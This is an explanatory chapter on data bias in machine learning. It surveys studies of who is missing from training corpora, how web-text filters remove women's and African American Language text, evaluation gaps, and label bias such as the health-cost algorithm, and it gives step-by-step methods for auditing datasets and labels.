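Datasets can miss people who are hard to reach. Suresh and Guttag give the example of data collected through smartphone apps, which under-represent older people and people on low incomes because these groups are less likely to own a smartphone. Medical data on a condition may cover only the patients who seemed ill enough for further screening. Researchers have widely used ImageNet, a dataset of 1.2 million images, to train and compare image classifiers. About 45% of its images came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. In 2017 Shreya Shankar and colleagues found that a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse in several categories, such as "bridegroom", on pictures from countries like Pakistan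 and India than on those from North America and Western Europe.

Representation bias can also arise without any mistake in data collection, when someone uses a model in another place or keeps using it after the population has changed. Data that represent Boston well may not represent Indianapolis, and data from Boston 30 years ago may not represent the city today.

It is often hard to tell who is missing from language data. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 13,462 records of datasets described in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology. Only 18.2% of the records contained explicit evidence of which country the data represented. A dataset's language isn't enough to identify the country, since a dataset in Spanish could represent Spain, Mexico or Peru. Five countries (the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany) accounted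 for 36.4% of the links between datasets and countries, while 39 of the world's 197 countries had none.

A country with no record in this catalogue may still have data. Nwatu and colleagues also built a smaller collection by hand, searching more widely and paying particular attention to neglected countries, and it covered 192 of the 197. The gaps in the larger catalogue are therefore partly due to a lack of documentation.

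### What filters remove

Developers filter web text before training on it, which can also exclude people whose writing they did collect. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several common filters to a random sample of Common Crawl. Keeping only English left 28.2% of the tokens. The RefinedWeb dataset's rules, which also discard repetitive pages and pages with too few common English words, left 13%. The DCLM-Baseline rules, which then remove duplicates and pages with low quality scores, left 2.1%.

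*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) examined which people such filters remove. The researchers searched five Common Crawl samples, each of about 103,000 English documents, for people's names and looked up each person's gender and origin in a dataset based on Wikidata, a public database. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each of seven filters removed. The category "post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

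| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
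| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters are meant to remove harmful text. All except Perspective, which made almost no difference, removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men of the same origin. The last two select for quality by keeping documents that resemble Wikipedia or a collection of pages popular on Reddit, and they removed mentions of men at higher rates.

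This is partly because the Shutterstock list consists largely of sexual words. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such text is not necessarily bad to remove, but removing it changes which women remain in the data.

The removal rates are a poor guide to how much filtering changes the balance between women and men. Women made up about 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. Based on the table, the Shutterstock list would lower that to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%. Most of the shortage of women existed before filtering. Some of it may come from Wikidata, which lists more men than women, so the researchers could identify men more easily.

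A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), also counted general words for gender and origin. The researchers began with sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Within that set, the Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages do not estimate how many of all such sentences on the web the list would remove, because the set excludes every sentence that passed all four filters.

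Two annotators then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. This suggests the filters discard much harmless writing. However, the researchers chose many of the sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them, so the figure may not hold for filtered text in general.

Developers might be able to filter less. Mohri and colleagues found that, with enough computing power, models trained on unfiltered text did better than those trained on any of five filtered versions. Their main comparison used a sample of only 670 million tokens, and they estimate that getting the same result on the full crawl could take about 10³⁰ operations. They scored the models on how well they predicted three collections of text, such as educational web pages, so it is unclear whether people whose writing the filters discard would get a better model.

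### African American Language in 12 corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured the quantity and quality of African American Language (AAL) in training data. AAL is a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people. One of its features is the habitual "be", as in "He be driving". The researchers ran a classifier over 12 publicly available, mostly English pretraining corpora, or collections of text, and counted the documents for which AAL was the most likely label. They used samples of four corpora that were too large to classify in full.

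The share of documents labelled AAL ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational text, to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered. C4 exists in versions with and without the block list of sexual words that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested. The classifier labelled 447,032 of the 395 million documents in the unfiltered version as AAL, and 280,604 of the 365 million in the filtered version. The list therefore removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled AAL.

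Deas and colleagues next tested 16 automated filters that score text for language, toxicity or quality. They gave each filter equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 texts that their classifier rated as very likely to be AAL or White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with White Americans. Thirteen of the 16 filters were, on average, more likely to remove the AAL texts. In a second test, which used AAL from known sources, 11 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations than tweets or hip hop lyrics. Since such transcripts are rare online, Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

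Three native speakers of AAL who had studied linguistics read 1,054 texts from C4. They thought 51% of the texts with features of AAL in the filtered version were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to have been written by a human, and others were posts by companies imitating the dialect. A separate comparison found that about 12% of the documents labelled AAL in filtered C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which are authentic AAL but differ from the way most people talk to a chatbot.

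The annotators judged that 24.5% of the AAL texts in filtered C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a model to generate. These two figures are much less reliable than the others. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, was 0.62 on whether a native speaker had written a text, but only 0.19 on appropriateness and −0.02 on stereotypes. With agreement that low, three other native speakers might have produced quite different percentages.

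### Checking the detector

All the counts of AAL documents depend on the classifier, which researchers had trained on Twitter posts. Deas and colleagues compared its labels with their annotators' judgements, grouping documents by the probability of AAL that the classifier assigned.

| Classifier's probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | Share in which annotators found AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
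| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

Applying these rates to all 60,204 documents in the table gives about 25,300 that contain AAL, or 42%. Annotators also confirmed a smaller share of texts where the classifier was more certain, when the share should have been larger. Many false matches were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, that resemble AAL vocabulary.

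This weakens the first test of the 16 filters. Deas and colleagues chose texts that the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, but annotators confirmed fewer than a third of such texts in C4. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, some filters may have been removing lists of names, which a developer might be right to discard.

How much AAL the classifier misses also matters. An auditor can correct a count using precision, the share of flagged texts that are actually AAL, and recall, the share of AAL texts that the classifier flags.

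estimated true number = number flagged × precision ÷ recall

The detector flagged 60,204 documents with a precision of 42%, so the estimate is about 25,300 genuine texts if it found them all and about 50,600 if it found only half. The table gives precision but not recall, so the published shares could be too high or too low. The main finding would hold even if the error were large, because three times the highest share (0.18%) is still only 0.54%.

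### Regional English and regional text

In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compared American and British English, which differ less and are easier to count. They collected 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as words ending in "-ize" and "-ise". They also built a detector that splits a text into short phrases and looks up how often each phrase appears in American and in British books. On 1,500 news passages, half from HuffPost and half from the BBC, the detector identified the variety correctly 93% of the time.

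By this measure, American English made up 72% to 80% of the evidence in each of six pretraining corpora. In 21 post-training datasets, 76% of the words that matched one of the pairs were in the American form. Nayeem and Rafiei test these shares against an even split, which isn't an obvious target. A developer with mostly American customers might want American English to make up more than half, and one serving India or Nigeria, where British conventions became established, might want much less.

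The *FineWeb-CLaR* audit (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) used only web addresses to assign regions to the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large collections of web text. The method could not place 74% of the documents. Among those it placed, the largest combination of language and region was English from Britain, with 1.33 billion documents. This is probably because many British sites have addresses ending in ".uk", while American sites mostly use ".com", which does not indicate a region.

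Even the region labels that Al Ghussin and colleagues were most confident in matched the region declared in the page's code only 41% of the time. They therefore recommend using the labels to find broad gaps in coverage and warn against treating them as evidence of where authors live. They found that the amount of text varied between regions by a factor of more than 100. Each of the 266 combinations of region and cultural topic had at least 50 documents.

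### When the test set has the same gap

If the test data lack the same people as the training data, testing will not reveal the model's failures on them. This is evaluation bias, and the best-known example comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) classified the faces in two public benchmarks by skin type, using a scale approved by dermatologists. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%, according to Suresh and Guttag.

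Buolamwini and Gebru then assembled a new set of faces balanced by gender and skin type, and used it to test three commercial systems that classify faces as female or male. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and up to 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The older benchmarks would have hidden most of this disparity. Suppose, to simplify, that a system is wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everyone else. On IJB-A, where darker-skinned women make up 4.4% of the test set, its overall error rate would be about 2.3%. If they made up a quarter of the test set, the error rate would be 9.3%.

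Suresh and Guttag report that after the study, developers tested other algorithms on more balanced sets of faces, which encouraged them to build models that work well for all groups. The study's error rates are for products sold in 2018, not current ones.

Balancing the test set raises the average error rate but doesn't show which group has the errors. The tester needs disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each group. The groups should include combinations, because separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would have understated the problem for darker-skinned women. The tester also has to choose which errors to report. Suresh and Guttag note that police using a risk score may care most about dangerous people it misses, while the communities they police may care more about harmless people it flags.

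Similar gaps exist in the data that developers use to evaluate chatbots. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors to its website which of two answers they prefer. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 of the site's conversations and found that 76.3% were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each. A sample that matched the languages of internet users would have had about 31 in Arabic. A model could become much worse in Arabic without losing its place in a ranking based on such data.

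Many languages have no benchmark. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) counted the languages in evaluation datasets and found only two from Oceania, where people speak more than 1,400. Some groups lack benchmarks even though text is available. FineWeb and FineWeb-2 contain 3 million documents in Bosnian from Bosnia, but none of the 277 cultural benchmarks that Al Ghussin and colleagues reviewed covers Bosnians as a regional group. A developer could train a model on that text and still not know how well it serves Bosnians.

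### How to audit a dataset

The auditor first identifies the population that the system will serve, using information from outside the dataset. For a city's housing chatbot, that information might be census data and records of the languages residents use to contact the housing office. Without this baseline, the auditor could only compare the dataset with an even split between groups or with another dataset.

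The next step is to count how much of the data comes from each group, in absolute numbers and percentages, and from how many sources. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that in 34% of their combinations of language and region, more than half of the documents came from a single website, so a large count may reflect one news portal or one machine-translated site. Sampling can also make a group look missing. In an early version of their audit, the Caribbean had too little text to count as covered because they had used a sample of FineWeb with only about a fiftieth of the English text. When they counted everything, the gap disappeared.

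The auditor then checks the detector against human labels. People who know the group's language should label a random selection of texts without seeing the detector's answers. The selection should cover every level of the detector's confidence and include texts it rejected, because recall cannot be estimated without them. Some categories will fail this check. When Al Ghussin and colleagues compared their automatic labels for cultural topics with labels that two annotators had agreed on, only 19% to 22% matched. The annotators also often disagreed with each other (kappa = 0.25), so the categories may be too vague to count.

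An auditor with a reliable counter can repeat the count after each filter. The C4 figures, for example, show a 37% loss at one identifiable step, which a developer could change. Counting only the final corpus would show that AAL was scarce, but not whether the block list or the original crawl caused the scarcity. Reading some of what each filter removed also helps, since spam and ordinary conversation call for different responses.

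The last step is to test the model on each group separately, because having little data on a group doesn't always lead to poor results. A model may do well on a small group that resembles a large one, and poorly on a group with plenty of low-quality text. If the error rate is around 10%, measuring it to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 test cases from each group. To check whether a shortage of data contributed to a group's poor results, the developer can add suitable examples and retrain the model, as the engineer with the smile detector did.

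### When the data are closed

Auditors usually can't follow all these steps for commercial chatbots. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers did not release their filtering code. The surveyed reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention how the developers filtered harmful text. Auditors can still ask for counts by language and region before and after each filter, which developers could provide without sharing the text.

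If the developer refuses to share its training data, auditors can use open corpora as a rough substitute, since many of them come from the same web crawl and some try to reproduce commercial datasets. But the company may also have licensed books, bought conversations or used filters that nobody outside knows about.

The model can also provide some evidence. Many developers publish their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers generally keep common strings of letters whole and break rare ones into pieces, so a spelling that needs more pieces was probably rarer in the text used to build the tokenizer. Nayeem and Rafiei found that tokenizers generally needed fewer pieces for American forms than for British ones. They also tested ten models on matched texts with equal numbers of tokens, and the British versions were harder for all ten to predict. Both results are consistent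 with a shortage of British English in the training data. But developers sometimes reuse an earlier model's tokenizer, which reflects the earlier model's data.

An outsider can test a system's performance by group without access to its training data, using only the system's answers and enough cases with known correct answers. Such a test can show that a chatbot makes more mistakes in Hindi than in English. A shortage of Hindi text in the training data is one possible cause, but poor translations in that data or faulty ratings during post-training could produce the same result.

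## Measurement bias: when the recorded variable is a poor stand-in

A dataset can include plenty of people from every group and still be wrong about some of them. Suppose a benefits office uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, and records it by adding up the wages that reach a person's bank account in a month. Income leaves out wealth, so an artist with a fortune but low earnings looks poor. The recorded income can also be wrong. Someone paid on 30 March and again on 29 April may seem to earn twice their real wage, because both payments fall within one monthly period. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) give both examples in *Measurement and Fairness* and report that Human Rights Watch found the payday error in Universal Credit, a British benefits system.

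An auditor needs to distinguish the quantity that matters, the proxy chosen for it, and the recording of that proxy. Better payroll records would fix the payday error, but the artist would still look poor because the proxy itself is poorly chosen.

Suresh and Guttag describe several ways measurement can differ between groups. If a factory watches one group of workers more closely, it will record more of that group's mistakes. Doctors miss or misdiagnose painful conditions more often in women than in men, so a diagnosis is a worse proxy for illness in women. A college that defines success as high grades overlooks students who succeed in other ways.

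### Random error and error that differs by group

A ruler gives a slightly different height each time, but if the errors average zero, they cancel out over many measurements. On dating websites, both sexes exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more, according to a study that Jacobs and Wallach cite. Averaging a million profiles would give a very precise figure, but it would still be too high.

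With enough data, a model trained on labels whose errors are random and average zero will end up close to the model that correct labels would have produced. Suresh and Guttag say this of purely random error in general, which is too optimistic about features. Random error in a feature makes it look less informative than it is, however large the dataset.

Many labels are yes-or-no records, such as whether a person has a disease, and there the errors need not cancel out. The rate in the records depends on the detection rate (the share of real cases that someone records) and the false-recording rate (the share of other people wrongly recorded as cases):

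recorded rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-recording rate

Suppose that 20% of the people in each of two groups of 1,000 have the disease. Clinics detect 90% of the cases in group A and 50% of those in group B, and make no false diagnoses. The recorded rates are then 18% in group A and 10% in group B. As with the hiring ratings, more data would not help. With 10,000 people in each group, the recorded rates would still be about 18% and 10%. If clinics detected 90% of cases in both groups, both recorded rates would be 18%, which is too low but creates no false gap between the groups.

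An audit cannot detect this problem from the records alone. Clinics would record a rate of 10% if the true rate were 10% and they found every case, or if it were 40% and they found a quarter. Equal recorded rates do not rule out the problem either. If clinics also gave a false diagnosis to 10% of the healthy people in group B, its recorded rate would rise to 18%, the same as group A's, but 80 of its 180 diagnoses would be wrong and 100 sick people would still be undiagnosed.

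### The health-cost algorithm

American health systems run care management programmes that offer people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used tool.

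The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict their medical costs for the coming year. The health system treated this prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues had much better access than most outside auditors. For 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, they had the algorithm's inputs and scores, and medical records that showed how ill each patient turned out to be. They knew which label the algorithm was trained on. Their test was whether Black and White patients with the same risk score, R, were equally healthy on average, where H is a measure of health:

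E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

The gap nearly vanished when the researchers compared costs. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the algorithm was predicting its label about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system,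 and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Spending therefore reflected access to care as well as health.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions, which could not be known in advance.

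They also trained new models that differed only in their label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

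Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 26.7%. This result is the better guide to what a new label can achieve because it comes from a model that a hospital could run.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, and kept the rest of the method the same, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

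Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, close to the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Why the usual checks passed

A test set has the same label as the training data, so an ordinary accuracy test could only measure how well the algorithm predicted costs. Checking whether the algorithm used race would also have missed the bias, because race was not one of its inputs.

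Selection by illness would have chosen more Black patients than the algorithm did, because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients. Someone comparing only selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, since they made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically selected.

Accuracy can also be a poor way to detect label errors that affect only one group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports an experiment on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, in which the researchers changed positive labels in the disadvantaged gender group to negative. Even with all of them changed, a simple model's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on positive and negative cases) fell only from 0.77 to 0.73.

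Fairness tests that rely on the label have the same weakness. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if labelling errors are equally common in every group, a model with equal error rates on the recorded labels also detects true cases equally often in each group. If labelling errors are more common in some groups than in others, a model can appear fair on the recorded labels when it isn't.

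Suppose a screening model flags 70% of diagnosed people and 20% of undiagnosed people in both group A and group B, so it appears to treat the groups equally. The undiagnosed people include 20 undetected cases in group A and 100 in group B. If the model also flags 70% of these undetected cases, it flags 18.75% of the healthy people in group A and 13.75% in group B. Healthy people in group A therefore get false alarms at a higher rate, but this difference would not appear in a test that uses the recorded labels.

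### Construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms of this kind come from treating a concept and its measure as the same thing. Like Friedler and colleagues, they call the quantity that matters, such as need for care or teaching ability, a "construct". A measure is reliable if it gives similar results for similar inputs. One experienced New York teacher's effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year, which was good reason to doubt the measure's reliability.

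Medical cost is probably quite reliable, since an insurer can add up the same claims twice and get the same total. Its weakness is construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to represent. Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects, several of which apply directly to the health-cost algorithm.

Content validity concerns whether a measure covers the concept and nothing else. Cost fails as a measure of health need because it also reflects access to care. Convergent validity concerns whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, but those must be sound themselves. Two crime-risk scores may agree closely because both count arrests as crimes, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement can create a false sense of security. Predictive validity concerns whether a measure predicts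 related facts that were not used to construct it. Cost fails here too, because patients with the same predicted need differed in health.

A measure should also not track things unrelated to the construct (discriminant validity). Given the scale of racial health disparities in the United States, Jacobs and Wallach consider it a warning sign that only 18% of selected patients were Black. But 18% is higher than the Black share of patients in the study, so an auditor would need data on illness to recognise that it is too low.

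*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models that grade other models' answers, where the grade is a proxy for the answers' quality.

### How to audit a label

The auditor first writes down the intended quantity in ordinary words, without looking at the dataset's columns. For the care programme, that would be how much a patient will benefit from extra help. The health system assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, then used cost to represent need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether cost represents need, but the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most could also be wrong if some very ill patients gain little from the programme.

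Stating the purpose also makes it easier to judge arguments for the label. Cost was an understandable choice, since saving money was one of the programme's aims and an industry comparison of ten widely used algorithms also judged them on cost. But such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, so even a hospital concerned about money might do better to predict avoidable costs.

Next, the auditor finds a measure that is independent of the process under suspicion. This may mean checking a sample of cases by hand, and the sample has to include cases with a negative label. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows why. It examines an estimate of how remote work relates to pay, based on job advertisements that an AI model had labelled as remote or not. About 95% of the advertisements labelled remote were for remote jobs, yet the estimate was nearly 40% too low because the model had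 missed many other remote jobs. In the study, the person checking each advertisement also can't see the pay, since a high salary might make them more inclined to call the job remote.

The auditor then sorts people into bands by the system's score and compares the independent measure between groups within each band. If people in one group are consistently sicker, or better at the job, than others in the same band, the score understates their health needs or ability.

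Finally, the developer retrains the model on a different label, keeping the people, features and training method the same. A large change in whom the model selects shows that the choice of label matters. If the selection changes little, both labels may have the same flaw, or the gap may have another cause.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, show how hard it can be to tell such causes apart. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions scores, which run from 4 to 20, as correct. They added an average of b points to men's scores and subtracted the same average from women's. They trained models on the altered scores, using text embeddings of the applications with the gender field removed.

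To measure each model's bias, they compared its predictions for male and female versions of the same application. Their theory predicts this difference in points:

bias towards men = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

The figure 0.912 measures how strongly the embeddings reveal gender. It is how much the estimated probability that the applicant is a man rises, on average, when the application's names, pronouns and similar signs change from female to male. With b = 1, the bias is about 1.15 points in men's favour. Deleting the gender field therefore did little to stop the model from learning the biased label.

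With b = 0, however, the model favoured women by 0.67 points even though nobody had altered the label. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings missed relevant information correlated with gender, so the model used signs of gender instead. Models with more information showed almost no bias. The researchers suggest that missing information could also explain why Amazon's hiring program marked down the word "women's", which people usually attribute to biased hiring records.

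They propose having a language model score each application on hundreds of criteria chosen by experts, such as past coursework, and training the selection model on those scores. This gives the selection model fewer signs of gender to use. In their tests, it reduced the gaps between groups and improved the quality of the selected applicants. But it depends on experts choosing criteria that suit everyone and on the language model applying them evenly.

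### When no independent measure exists

Some recent methods look for biased labels using only the labels and a model. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied images in which annotators had outlined an object, such as a patch of diseased skin. They divided the images into parts and predicted the outlines in each part with a model trained on the others. They counted a suspected error where a confident prediction contradicted the annotator. They could then compare how common these errors were in each group and check whether annotators had drawn the outlines too large or too small. In one controlled test with 30,000 pictures of faces, they shrank the outlines for some of the women.

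*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) estimates how much each training example affects the model and flags examples whose estimated effect is unusual. The researchers tested this method on handwritten digits and chest X-rays whose labels they had deliberately changed.

Both methods help choose which labels a person should check, but they are less likely to find an error that the model itself has learned. Parikh and colleagues caution that their measures are only indirect estimates and may reflect the model's own systematic mistakes. The health-cost algorithm would be difficult for such methods because its fault lay in using costs to represent health. The recorded costs were correct, and the algorithm's predictions matched them for both groups.

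An auditor can also work out how wrong the labels would have to be to change a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive limits for a model's true error rates when some cases never enter the records. Let N be the number of people without a recorded case, F the number of them whom the model flags, and h the number who are really hidden cases. If there are no false recordings, and h is no larger than F, the share of true non-cases that the model flags must satisfy:

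(F − h) / (N − h) ≤ true false-alarm rate ≤ F / (N − h)

The lower limit applies if the model flagged every hidden case, and the upper limit if it flagged none. In group B, N is 900, F is 180 and h is 100, so the true rate lies between 10% and 22.5%. In group A, N is 820, F is 164 and h is 20, so it lies between 18% and 20.5%. The ranges overlap, so without further assumptions the auditor can't tell which group has the higher false alarm rate. In practice h is unknown, so the auditor tries a range of values to see when the conclusion could reverse. Fogliato and colleagues found on two real criminal justice datasets that even a small bias in the labels could put a finding in doubt.

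In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) built a general tool for such calculations. They judged that 69% of the benchmark datasets they examined used a proxy label. In one of their tests, with up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, the worst-case gap in error rates reached its mathematical maximum.

Fawkes and colleagues found that comparisons of selection rates held up best, because they do not depend on the label. These comparisons are therefore robust to label error but cannot detect it, and the health-cost algorithm would have passed such a comparison. The team advises starting with as few assumptions as possible. Extra assumptions narrow the range of possible answers, but the narrower range is misleading if those assumptions are unrealistic.

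### Errors in the auditor's own measures

An independent measure can have the same kind of bias as the label. A count of chronic conditions depends partly on diagnoses, so it may miss illnesses in people who seldom see a doctor. If undiagnosed illness was more common among Black patients, Obermeyer and colleagues underestimated the gap. Their clinical measurements help because they don't depend on a diagnosis, but the patient still had to be tested. One of them, HbA1c, reads low in people with G6PD deficiency, which is much more common among Black men than White men. Using several measures with different weaknesses is safer than relying on one.

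The auditor's record of who belongs to which group may also be a proxy. When records do not include race, auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants in one group and 60% in another of equal size, and the estimate assigns a fifth of each group to the other. If those errors are unrelated to approval, the measured rates will be 76% and 64%, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 20. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that estimated race mixes the groups' results like this and gives conditions under which the mixing must shrink the differences between them. A lender could therefore appear to treat the groups more equally than it does, even if its own records contained no errors.

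## Labels and preference ratings made by people and models

Some training labels, such as medical costs and diagnoses, come from existing records, but developers pay people called annotators to make other labels. To train a filter for abusive posts, for example, a developer needs posts that annotators have marked as abusive or acceptable. Annotators' errors, like doctors' errors, can differ between groups. A blood test can reveal a wrong diagnosis, but no comparable test shows whether a post is offensive, so annotators' errors are harder to check.

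### From a judgement to a label

The wording of a developer's instructions affects annotators' answers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which annotators answered "yes" for 42.5% of one group of tweets when asked whether a tweet could offend anyone, but for only 26.9% when asked whether it offended them. Some instructions give annotators rules to apply, while others ask for their personal taste. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for example, 3,603 people in five countries ranked chatbot answers by their own opinion. Annotators often have little say in which standard applies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that managers and clients often decide which values count.

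Several annotators usually label each item, and the developer combines their answers, often by majority vote. Suppose ten annotators read a joke about a religious minority, and three find it offensive while seven don't. A majority vote labels the joke "not offensive", and the training data don't record that three annotators disagreed. If the votes split the same way on 100 similar jokes, a filter that learns the labels perfectly will let all 100 through.

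How much this matters depends on who objected. If a different three people object each time, more or less at random, the vote may only be removing careless answers. But it removes a consistent view if the same three object every time because they belong to the religion. The count is seven to three either way, so the developer can tell the cases apart only by recording who gave each answer.

When a majority vote decides the label, hiring more annotators from the same pool makes a minority view less likely to become the label. If 30% of the pool would find a joke offensive, a random panel of three will label it offensive about 22% of the time, a panel of five about 16%, and a panel of 21 about 3%.

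### How toxicity labels penalised a dialect

In 2019 Sap and colleagues examined two sets of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech detectors. At least three annotators had labelled each of the 24,783 tweets in one set as hate speech, offensive or neither. Sap and colleagues estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American Language (AAL), which they call African American English. The dialect classifier they used later gave many false matches on web pages, but it had been trained on tweets. The correlation between the estimate and the label "offensive" was 0.42.

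Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, a model trained on these labels flagged 46.3% of those in AAL as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with White Americans. But its overall accuracy was higher on AAL (94.3% against 87.5%), so an auditor who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the model worked better for AAL speakers.

One possible explanation was that the AAL tweets in this set really were more offensive, since its creators had found them by searching for terms from a hate speech database. Sap and colleagues therefore ran the model on tweets from people who had reported their own race. On average, it gave tweets by African Americans a 20.0% probability of being offensive and tweets by White people 13.5%. The researchers acknowledge that treating this gap as bias assumes the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average. *Racial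 Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found evidence of racial bias in models trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

To find out why annotators had labelled AAL this way, Sap and colleagues gave 1,351 tweets to new annotators, about 75% of whom were White. Some saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and others were also told to consider the author's likely race. The share of AAL tweets that annotators thought could offend someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1% with the dialect information and to 30.1% with the instructions about race. This suggests that many annotators had mistaken ordinary AAL for insults, but the experiment could not rule out that some also answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

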